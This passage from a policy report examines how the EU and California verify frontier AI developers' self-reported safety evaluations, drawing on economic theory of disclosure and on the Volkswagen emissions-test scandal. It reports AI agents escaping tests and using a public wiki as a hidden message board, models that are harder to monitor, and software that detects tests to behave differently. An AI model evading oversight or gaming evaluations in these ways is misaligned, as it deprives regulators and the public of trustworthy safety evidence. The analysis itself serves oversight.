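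### When an outsider must test the model

Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless one of two exemptions applies. To count as independent under the Code, an evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and must be free to reach its own conclusions. The developer must provide adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse the evaluator's test runs without permission. The Model Report includes any available report from the evaluator.

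A developer can skip the outside test for a given risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur, and the new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on short benchmarks. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially increased. The exemption makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that has already gone through full testing. Applied honestly, it should not cover a model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors.

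The developer runs the benchmarks itself. If weak prompts lower the new model's score, that score can exempt the developer from the outside test most likely to expose the weak prompts. The reference model may also have had little scrutiny. Any model on the market before the Code's publication can qualify if the developer knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. A newer model can qualify once the developer has finished its own risk assessment and the AI Office has received the Model Report, whether or not the AI Office found the report convincing.

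Small gains in ability could also add up. The Code lets developers disregard minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. Suppose each new model scores two percentage points more than the last and then becomes the reference for the next. After ten releases, the score would have risen from 30% to 50%, the alarm threshold in the invented case, without an outsider testing any of the ten models. The Code partly guards against this by requiring a wide safety margin and a written justification, which the AI Office can challenge. But it doesn't expressly require developers to compare each new model with the last one that an outsider tested.

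Under the exemption for "similarly safe" models, developers also don't have to give independent evaluators access after release or publish a summary of the Model Report. For other models, signatories must normally give these evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases.

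The second exemption applies when a developer looks for a qualified evaluator and cannot appoint one. The developer has to start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and account for the missing outside test when it judges the risk. Christoph says few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models, and without an exemption a handful of busy organisations could hold up every release. But the developer also judges who is qualified and sets the terms of the work. If an evaluator declines because the access is poor or the schedule too short, the developer may be free to go ahead without an outside test.

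The extra uncertainty matters more to the developer when the model's score is close to the threshold. With a score of 30% and a threshold of 50%, the developer could widen its safety margin and still release the model. At 48%, release would be hard to defend. In either case, the developer must explain in the Model Report why it used no outside evaluator, so the AI Office can at least see which exemption it relied on, though the public may not be able to.

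### The power to look behind the report

Four articles of the Act give the Commission ways to check what a developer has reported and to act on what it finds.

| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and any other necessary information | To supervise any general-purpose model |
| 92 | Evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so | If the information under Article 91 is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risk |
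| 93 | Require the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Orders to reduce a risk require an evaluation that raises a serious and substantiated concern |
| 101 | Impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | After a breach of the Act, a deficient reply, a refusal of access or a failure to take required measures |

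For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Christoph gives a lower limit, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for poor replies and refused access, but the Future of Life Institute's account of Article 101 gives the same limit for all four grounds. If the limit is lower for procedural failures, a developer might find it cheaper to refuse an inspection than to allow one that finds violations.

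The EU's powers are meant to escalate. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that a developer that ignores a first request for information risks a fine only after the Commission sends a second. The EU AI Act's *Article 92* requires the AI Office to consult the board of member states before an evaluation and lets it hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before asking for access. Under Article 93, a developer can offer commitments during such a dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding.

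The Commission can learn about possible problems from sources other than the developer's documentation. A panel of independent scientists can decide by majority vote to send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, and the office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. National authorities can ask the Commission to act, and companies that build on a model can complain about its developer. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which the drafters of the Code had asked for.

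### Access equal to the developer's own staff

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for an evaluation. The European Commission adopted it on July 20, 2026, and it took effect on August 10. It lets the Commission specify the tools, components, conditions and deadline for access, as well as minimum speeds. Access can extend to source code, the model's weights, the computers that run the model and the ability to change the system's state during a test. It can include every level of access the developer's own employees have, and the developer may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

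This lets the Commission check much of the evidence behind a system card. A tester with ordinary access through a programming interface cannot be sure which version of the model is answering or what filters are in place. Someone with an employee's access could check both. In the invented case, the Commission's experts could switch off the model's refusals, repeat the 60 tasks with better prompts and write new tasks that the developer had never seen.

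The Commission can also require the developer to stop logging the Commission's work, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. Otherwise the developer could read the test questions in its own records and train the next model to answer them, or learn which weaknesses the Commission was looking for. Turning off the logs weakens security, because they would help to reveal a careless or dishonest expert. The Commission would also need to confirm that the developer had turned the logging off, and the regulation does not describe how.

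If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must examine their independence. It has to consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, any earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. This is probably unavoidable, since many people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with the companies that make them. The developer can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission can end the appointment if serious doubts arise.

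In urgent cases, if the Commission finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage, for instance to health, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The ordinary procedure is slower and leaves room for detailed argument. A developer has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and this period restarts each time it asks for information or access, up to a limit of ten years in most cases. It can also reopen a closed case if the developer's information proves to have been incomplete or misleading.

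### The first four months

The AI Office began with technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss risk assessments with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice". The AI Office planned to continue them after August 2 and to use formal powers where they were not enough. The dialogues can produce quick corrections, but the AI Office still learns mostly what developers choose to tell it.

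The first formal requests went out on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Mätzler notes that developers with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv wrote on August 26 that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week, while Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, dated the requests to the end of August.

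More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. A second set of questions went to some developers of the most advanced models and covered security, monitoring after release and how much access outside evaluators get. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that not every developer had received a request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some. Cornelißen cites a report that the requests went mainly to companies outside that dialogue. The AI Office may therefore have sent its first formal questions to the companies it knew least about, and relied on informal talks with some developers of the most capable models.

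That changed after the summer's incidents. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that by October 12 the Commission was demanding answers from OpenAI and Anthropic about the risks of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published two days later, reports that the AI Office sent formal requests after it judged the documents the two companies had volunteered to be insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). This is the clearest sign so far that the AI Office does not simply accept what developers offer.

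The EU's rules on incidents are also stricter than California's. Under the Code, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody was hurt. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act of its break-in at Hugging Face. Critics have complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true if the notice came after the post.

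The timing of a second notice is also unclear. On September 7 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met its deadline. According to Cornelißen, The Next Web had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the episode weeks before they confirmed it publicly on September 5.

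*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. One likely reason is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and one of the models in OpenAI's test was used this way. The Code commits signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but a voluntary code cannot widen the law it helps companies follow. A court may therefore eventually have to decide how far the Commission can look into a developer's internal testing.

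In November the Commission sent both companies further questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents shows how much the Commission still depends on self-reporting, since it relies on the developers' own count.

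Staffing limits how often it can do anything else. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people in late July. The Code's drafters had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit, and the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Code requires every signatory to consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Testing one model from each of 15 developers for all four would take 60 evaluations. If the 36 staff did nothing else, worked in teams of four and needed 20 business days for each evaluation, they would finish after roughly seven months, by which time most of the developers would owe new reports.

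The AI Office can hire outside experts, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, but it will have to choose which claims to check. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament argued that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing use.

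The Commission has not announced an evaluation under Article 92. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September 10, but Cornelißen does not describe this as a use of the AI Office's powers. In September Regnier raised the possibility of recalling models "in extreme cases", but no recall has followed. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies on December 6, and cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month. The Commission had not fined anyone under these rules by then. Four months is a short time for such a case. When the Commission began enforcing its Digital Services Act against large online platforms in 2023, it opened proceedings within months, but none of the early ones led to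 a fine in the first year.

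## When self-reporting can be trusted in theory

California and the EU rely heavily on developers' reports partly because they have too few government testers. There are also serious arguments for leaving much of the work to companies, and economists have studied for more than forty years when a reader can believe an interested party's report.

### The case for relying on developers

Singer and colleagues call the approach behind SB 53 "trust but verify" and trace it to the June 2025 California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Governor Newsom commissioned. They start from what they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that an early rule may lock in a policy that doesn't work, but waiting leaves the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 addresses this by letting companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safeguards while lawmakers gather evidence for better rules.

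Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, explain when this kind of approach makes sense. A government can require a particular technology, such as a chimney filter, or a particular result, such as keeping emissions under a limit. It can also use what they call management-based regulation, which requires a firm to study its own hazards, write a plan and, usually, follow it. Requiring a technology works well when firms are alike and change slowly, and requiring a result works well when the regulator can measure it cheaply. When neither condition holds, management-based regulation may be the best option.

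Frontier AI seems to fit this description, since models change quickly and nobody can count the catastrophes a safeguard prevented. Coglianese and Lazer add that firms may comply more readily with rules they wrote themselves, because they find those rules reasonable.

One of their arguments applies less well to AI. The US chemical accident rules they studied covered more than 25,000 facilities, too many for any agency to know in detail. If only 5 to 15 companies fall under the EU's strictest rules, as the drafters of its Code expected, a regulator with enough skilled staff could get to know every one.

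The results in food safety were mixed. In the late 1990s the US government began requiring meat and fish processors to identify where contamination could occur, set limits at those points and keep records. According to Coglianese and Lazer, the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44 of them, nearly always because the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. The department had inspectors at every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Inspectors visited fish processors once a year. About half the time, the product line the inspector had picked wasn't running, so the inspector reviewed only the paperwork.

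Even so, Salmonella contamination fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the type of meat, and the combined rate of seven bacterial infections fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that other causes may have contributed, but the figures suggest that a flawed plan can be better than none. The figures exist only because the government tested meat and tracked illness itself. A regulator that sees only developers' own scores has no comparable measure. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* concluded that such strategies can help but are probably not reliable enough to be the main way of protecting the environment.

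### The case against

The main argument for relying on a company's self-reporting is that the company can see hazards that outsiders can't. Coglianese and Lazer point out that those hazards may also be the easiest to hide. An inspector who doesn't know about a hazard won't notice that it is missing from the company's plan.

The rules can also discourage a company from looking for problems. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a firm deciding whether to study its own operations. The firm sees a 10% chance of finding a change that would earn it $1 million. It also sees a 10% chance of finding a change that would help only the public, and the regulator would force it to make that change at a cost of $2 million. The study would lose the firm $100,000 on average, so the firm skips it. An AI developer that must delay a model after a bad test result has a similar reason not to test thoroughly.

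The remedy is to require both the study and the follow-up, and to check both. Coglianese and Lazer think most cases call for this approach. They also think it demands the most of a regulator, because the regulator must see the data behind the firm's plan, have the skill to judge the plan, and find out whether the firm carried it out. SB 53 imposes both kinds of duty on large developers but gives the state no right to inspect the data.

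Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, focused on this gap in its 2025 paper *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. ARI called the law a good first step, but argued that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, and so might reach only egregious cases. It also objected that the law sets no minimum standard, so a developer could write in its framework that it does almost nothing about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant. California can amend its law fairly easily if this goes badly, but Congress may need years to change a federal law even when there is general agreement, so ARI wanted any federal law to let an agency update the rules.

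Supporters can reply that "trust but verify" was always meant to include verification. The California Report stated that "transparency alone is insufficient", in a passage that ARI quotes. It gave the example of tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence, and called for independent verification. Singer and colleagues agree that SB 53 should not be the final step, and want California to build its capacity for evaluation. But they also write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim, which is more than SB 53 achieves on its own.

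The Carnegie report discloses that several people who worked on it have since changed jobs. Tino Cuéllar, who also helped lead the California Report, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another contributor, works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' confidential reports. These moves don't make the argument wrong, but they show that companies and governments draw on the same small group of experts.

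Both sides want verification, but they disagree about its timing. A state that collects reports for several years before it can check them still learns something, and it may find out where checks would be most useful. But if developers' reports consistently understate the danger, the rules that lawmakers base on them will be too weak.

### When it pays to confess

Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1991) showed how a regulator can make it worthwhile for companies to report their own violations. In the paper's model, someone commits a harmful act only if the gain is at least as large as the expected penalty, which is the chance of an inspection multiplied by the fine.

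Suppose the fine is $900 million and the chance of an inspection is 10%, so the expected penalty is $90 million. If the authority lets violators confess and pay slightly less than $90 million, they will confess. The incentive to break the rule hardly changes, but the authority no longer has to inspect those who confessed. If 20 out of 100 companies have broken the rule, it only has to inspect 10% of the other 80, which means about 8 inspections instead of 10.

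Self-reporting lets a regulator carry out fewer inspections, but the scheme still depends on them. If the probability of inspection falls to zero, so does the expected penalty, and no company will pay anything to confess.

The model also implies that companies reporting no harm should face the highest chance of inspection, while those that admit to the most serious harm need no inspection because they have already accepted the largest payment. The penalty for lying should be as high as possible, and companies that told the truth should face no extra penalty. Kaplow and Shavell note that research on costly auditing generally reaches similar conclusions about penalties and which reports to check.

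An early example of that research is the economist Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly verification, in which a lender must pay for an inspection to see how much a borrower's project earned. The cheapest arrangement is a fixed repayment, with an inspection only if the borrower reports earning too little to pay it. A developer's report of a low score on a dangerous-ability test resembles a borrower's report of low earnings, since both save money for whoever makes them. A regulator with few testers should therefore assign many of them to models that developers describe as safe, especially if the models do very well on ordinary benchmarks.

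Regulators naturally focus on developers that admit to problems. The Federal Trade Commission and the EU's AI Office both questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, the first two companies to disclose that their models had escaped from tests. This was reasonable given how serious the incidents were. But if regulators investigate only the developers that disclose incidents, other developers have a reason to stay silent.

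### What it takes to deter a lie

The same model gives a rough minimum for the fine. Suppose the developer in the invented case from the beginning of the report would gain $50 million by reporting 18 successes rather than 33, because it would avoid delaying a release. Let G be the gain, p the probability that the regulator catches and fines the developer, and F the fine. The fine deters the lie only if p × F is at least G.

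If a developer gained $50 million from a lie, California's maximum penalty of $1 million would leave it $49 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught, so a single penalty of this size could not deter it. For a developer with a turnover of $30 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% is $900 million, and lying stops being profitable once the probability of being caught and fined, p, exceeds 50/900, or about 5.6%. If 15 developers each released one model a year, the AI Office could exceed that figure by thoroughly testing one model chosen at random each year, provided that the test always exposed a lie and always led to the full fine.

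A regulator can't count on the fine being $900 million or the gain being only $50 million. If the fine were $90 million, p would have to be about 56%. The gain could also be much larger, since $50 million is only about 15 hours' revenue for a company of this size. If the gain were $250 million, p would have to be about 28% even with the full fine, and if it were more than $900 million, no probability would be high enough.

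Inspectors also make mistakes. Kaplow and Shavell show that wrongly punishing honest companies weakens deterrence, just as missing lies does, because honesty no longer protects a company from punishment. If inspectors missed 30% of lies and condemned 10% of honest reports, the chance of an inspection in the $50 million case would have to rise from 5.6% to 9.3%.

This calculation leaves out several factors. A developer caught lying may lose customers and staff. If exposure cost it $200 million in business, lying would stop paying in California once p reached about 25%, despite the small fine. Victims might also sue if the model later caused harm. Lying repeatedly increases both the gains and the risks, so it changes the calculation mainly if the discovery of one lie leads investigators to earlier ones. California's penalties also depend on the number of violations, but a court would have to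 count at least 50 before the penalties matched the gain.

A developer that makes an honest error isn't weighing the gains from lying against the fine, so even a large fine for lying doesn't address such errors. A penalty for careless testing might reduce them, because it would give the developer a reason to look for its own mistakes.

### Treating silence as bad news

A regulator can sometimes get full disclosure without fining companies for silence, by assuming the worst about anything a company leaves out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated this with a seller who knows how many apples are in a box that holds up to 100, and a buyer who doesn't. The seller can be vague but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples later. If the seller promises "at least six", the buyer should assume there are six, since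 a seller with seven would have said so. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to give the exact number.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a wider class of situations, including a regulated firm that wants to influence its regulator. In the invented case, suppose the developer doesn't disclose how many of the 42 failures were refusals. The regulator could assume that all of them were, and that the model would otherwise have solved every task and scored 60 out of 60. The developer could then lower this worst case to 33 by revealing that the model refused only 15 tasks. It could lower it further by testing a version without refusals on those 15 tasks and showing that this version failed most of them.

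Self-reporting works only if the regulator can check what the developer reports. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's claim that its safeguards are adequate is closer to the doctor's claim. Even a precise figure, such as 15 refusals, is no use to a regulator that can't see the logs and has no other way to catch a lie.

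Milgrom's result also assumes that the reader can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," which regulators usually can't do. To them, a developer that never ran a test with search tools looks the same as one that ran it and hid the result. Regulators can't practically assume the worst about every possible test, because there is no end to the tests a developer might have run. A compulsory list of tests and conditions would help, because the regulator would know which results to expect and could treat a gap as a warning.

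Grossman proposes a warranty for claims that are too costly to check. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car was built but can easily tell when it breaks down. If the seller offers less than a full warranty, the buyer has reason to doubt the car's quality. An AI developer could similarly accept full liability for harm from its model. This would be most informative for fairly common, moderate harms, because a catastrophe might not happen until years after the regulator had to decide, and the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

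### Choosing the lowest of five true scores

Even if everything a developer publishes is true and the regulator can check it, the developer can still mislead by choosing what to publish. Milgrom showed that when a reader can take in only some of the evidence, there is an equilibrium in which the sender always reports the most favourable pieces. On a test for dangerous abilities, the most favourable results are the lowest scores.

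In another invented example, a model's true score is 52%, just above the 50% threshold. The developer runs the test five times and publishes only the lowest result. The scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points, about what one would expect if each run used 150 new tasks. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true score. The published figure is therefore about 4.7 points too low on average, or roughly 47.3%.

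| Number of runs | Average gap between the lowest score and the true one | Chance that at least one score is below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 31% |
| 2 | 2.3 points | 52% |
| 5 | 4.7 points | 84% |
| 10 | 6.2 points | 98% |

Every score is real, so checking the published one would reveal nothing wrong. A reader who knew there had been five runs could add the 4.7 points back, but most readers don't know how many runs there were. In practice the runs might also differ in their prompts and tools. The lowest score would then probably come from the weakest set-up, and the gap could be much wider than 4.7 points.

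*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people allowed for the selection of the evidence they were shown, but not enough. One participant, the sender, saw a hidden number and up to 50 imprecise clues about it. The sender could show another participant, the receiver, at most one clue in some versions and at most three in others, and could not invent any. The receiver then guessed the number, and the sender wanted the guess to be as high as possible.

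Senders with more clues to choose from showed more favourable ones. Receivers became more sceptical, but their guesses were still too high. Receivers made mistakes of similar size when senders hid bad clues and when senders picked out good ones. Picking out good clues did more damage overall because it was much more common. A minority of senders held back favourable clues that would have misled the receiver, so some people are honest even when it is against their interest. A company racing its competitors to release a model may be less restrained.

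Unlike most readers of a system card, the receivers knew how many clues the sender had. Farina and colleagues conclude that requiring senders to disclose a fixed number of results does little when they have many to choose from. They also doubt that a direct ban on selection would be enforceable, because selection is hard to detect. It may be easier to detect in AI testing than in journalism or advertising, because test runs use computing time and normally leave logs. With a complete list of runs, a regulator could see that a developer had published one score out of five. The European Commission can already demand such a list.

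## Emissions testing: how Volkswagen passed tests its cars failed on the road

A dangerous product can pass an honestly scored test if it behaves differently during the test. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reports in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* that about 590,000 diesel vehicles from Volkswagen and its subsidiaries Audi and Porsche, from model years 2009 to 2016, met the limits on nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road, where some emitted up to 40 times the limit. Nitrogen oxides worsen asthma and other lung diseases. Regulators did not find out until 2015, although they had the company's test data, their own laboratories and the power to keep a car off the market, which is much more than California has for AI models.

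### Who ran the tests, and who paid

To sell a new car in the United States, a manufacturer needs an EPA certificate for each group of vehicles that share certain engine and emission-control features. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), an audit of the programme after the scandal, describes the process. The manufacturer runs the required tests and sends the data with its application. During a test, the car's wheels turn a set of rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds and instruments analyse the exhaust. The main schedule imitates city driving for 1,874 seconds, and the regulations specify when the car must speed up and slow down. Four more schedules cover rural roads, hot days, hard acceleration and cold weather.

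Manufacturers do most of this testing at their own facilities, as the EPA's *Testing at the National Vehicle and Fuel Emissions Laboratory* explains. The agency audits the data and repeats some of the tests in its own laboratory, choosing some vehicles at random and others because they look risky. Manufacturers must also test privately owned cars at about 10,000 and 50,000 miles, and the EPA borrows about 150 cars a year from their owners for its own tests. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) runs a separate approval process for the state.

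Manufacturers must also disclose and justify any part of the design that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and adjusts the emission controls in response. The law allows such an adjustment if, for example, it protects the engine from damage or happens only while the engine starts. If no exception applies, a part that weakens the controls in normal driving is a defeat device, and the EPA will not certify the car.

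European regulators left even more to the manufacturer. A carmaker could apply for approval to any of 28 national authorities and then sell the car throughout the EU, according to a briefing by the campaign group Transport & Environment (2016). The tests often took place in the carmaker's own laboratory, where a technical service, a specialist company paid by the carmaker, watched. Officials from Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Luxembourg later testified to a European Parliament inquiry, and Transport & Environment's *See, hear, speak no evil* reports that none of their authorities had checked how cars performed outside the official test.

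### How the software recognised a test

When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017, it agreed to a statement of facts with the Justice Department that describes how it committed the fraud. In 2006 its engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market. Their supervisors realised that they could not design a car that met a strict new limit on nitrogen oxides and that enough people would want to buy. The engineers wrote software that compared the car's driving pattern with the published test schedules. When the two matched, the emission controls worked well enough to pass. Otherwise, the car ran in a second mode that made the controls much less effective.

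Audi's engineers had a similar problem with a larger engine. Its exhaust system used a urea solution to remove nitrogen oxides, and the more it used, the bigger the tank had to be. Their software reduced the dose on the road, which left more room in the boot and let owners drive further between services.

Some engineers objected in the autumn of 2006. In November, a supervisor heard their objections, decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. In about 2012, some customers' cars developed faults, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. They also added a check on the angle of the steering wheel, because drivers don't steer during a test on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new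 version in existing cars during maintenance and told regulators and owners that it was an improvement.

### A study that cost about $69,000

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired a team at West Virginia University to measure what three diesel cars emitted on American roads. The team had proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options, and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The researchers fitted the cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and mountain roads. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) also tested two of the cars on rollers in its laboratory. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported the results. The legal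 limit was about 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre.

| Car | Emission control | On the road | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | Trap that stores nitrogen oxides | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | Urea injection | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, under 40% of the limit |
| C (another manufacturer) | Urea injection | At or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit on hilly rural roads | Not tested by CARB |

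Thompson and colleagues had checked the cars for fault codes beforehand and found none. The engines were warm during the road tests, so cold starts, which normally increase emissions, could not explain the excess. Car C used the same kind of urea system as car B and met the limit on most routes, which suggested that the technology could work. Car B averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, but met it on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour.

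The researchers limited their conclusions to these three cars. They found that two of them passed comfortably in the laboratory but failed badly on the road. This did not show that anyone had cheated, but it led CARB and the EPA to start asking questions.

Europe had similar warnings. In October 2014, almost a year before the scandal broke, ICCT (2014) published road measurements of 15 diesel cars over 97 trips and more than 6,400 kilometres. Most of the European data came from members of a working group that was helping the European Commission design an on-road test. Some of the people working on the rules therefore knew that laboratory results were unreliable, but the national authorities responsible for enforcement weren't testing cars on the road.

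### Eighteen months of explanations

CARB tested the Volkswagens again and asked the company increasingly detailed questions. Volkswagen formed a task force to answer them, and its supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. In October 2014 its employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems. The company kept offering repairs and new explanations into mid-2015.

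CARB recognized that Audi's larger engines might have the problem, but it relied on Audi to rule that out. It refused to approve the next year's models until Audi said the larger engines were unaffected. Audi gave that false assurance on March 24, 2015, and CARB approved the models the following day.

Regulators' power to withhold approval did more to expose the defeat device than their questions did. After they threatened not to certify the 2016 models, Volkswagen's supervisors approved a script for an August 19 meeting with CARB that continued to conceal the device. One employee disobeyed it and told the regulators that some cars treated their emissions differently on test rollers. A supervisor admitted to the device on September 3. On September 18 the EPA issued a formal notice of violation covering roughly 482,000 cars (California Air Resources Board, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen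 of Clean Air Act Violations*). When the EPA issued a second notice in November, about the larger engines, Volkswagen at first denied that they contained illegal software, but admitted it 17 days later.

The EPA gave its Inspector General three reasons for missing the fraud. Diesel cars were a very small part of the market, so they had not seemed to need special attention. Volkswagen had not disclosed the software, although the law required it to. And the agency's confirmatory tests used only the standard schedules, which the software could detect, so they had the same flaw as Volkswagen's tests.

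### Why the penalties had not deterred it

Volkswagen agreed in January 2017 to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists these alongside two 2016 settlements, worth $14.7 billion and $1 billion, over the cars on the road and the environmental damage. The four sums total $20 billion, or about $34,000 per affected U.S. vehicle. Worldwide, Volkswagen had installed the software in 11 million vehicles and had paid more than €32 billion by July 2026, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*.

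Outside experts told the Inspector General that they had expected reputational risk and severe American penalties to deter fraud. In the previous section's rule, F was enormous, but Volkswagen's staff seem to have thought p was close to zero. They also did not bear F themselves. The supervisor who approved the software in November 2006 left that post the following April, before the company had sold any of the cars. The task force did not present a superior with the possible fines per vehicle until 2014, when the West Virginia results came out.

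US prosecutors also charged six Volkswagen executives and employees when the company agreed to plead guilty. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison.

### Gaming the test within the rules

Official fuel-consumption figures in Europe also became less realistic, mostly without the use of defeat devices. The ICCT estimated that new cars' real-world consumption exceeded the official figures by about 8% in 2001 and about 39% in 2017. The old European test gave manufacturers a lot of freedom. For example, they could test in a warm laboratory with a fully charged battery and declare a figure up to 4% below the one they had measured.

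The test also left out hills and air conditioning, which helps explain the gap but not why it grew so much. Governments were tightening limits and basing car taxes on the official figure, so manufacturers had increasing reason to find every advantage the rules allowed. A government could prosecute Volkswagen for its software, but it had to change the test to deal with lawful advantages.

Many diesel cars reduced their emission controls at low or high outdoor temperatures, and manufacturers said this protected the engine. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in 2022 that such a design is illegal if the controls would be reduced for most of the year in normal driving.

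High emissions on the road do not by themselves prove that a car has an illegal device, and Volkswagen's case was unusually clear because the company confessed. Courts were still deciding cases against other carmakers in 2026. *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the companies largely won when the High Court in London ruled on July 10 on 20 sample cars from Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. Teknisk Ukeblad reports that the trial was the most important so far in 13 group actions with about 1.6 million claimants, and that the ruling will also bind some 800,000 similar claims against other manufacturers. The judge, Sara Cockerill, found limited breaches, and according to *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial* (Gulf News), the question of compensation remained open. Mercedes has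 since argued that it owes its customers nothing because they suffered no loss (*Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*, Law360).

### What regulators changed

Within a week of its first notice, the EPA warned manufacturers that it might test any vehicle using any driving pattern that could reasonably occur in normal use. Its staff now vary the standard driving schedules, invent new ones and measure emissions on the road with portable equipment. Volkswagen's settlement requires the company to test its own cars with the same type of equipment. The new tests soon led the EPA to accuse Fiat Chrysler, in January 2017, of using an illegal defeat device in diesel Jeep Grand Cherokees and Ram pickup trucks. The Inspector General concluded that the tests were effective but that the agency had no comprehensive measures of its programme's success.

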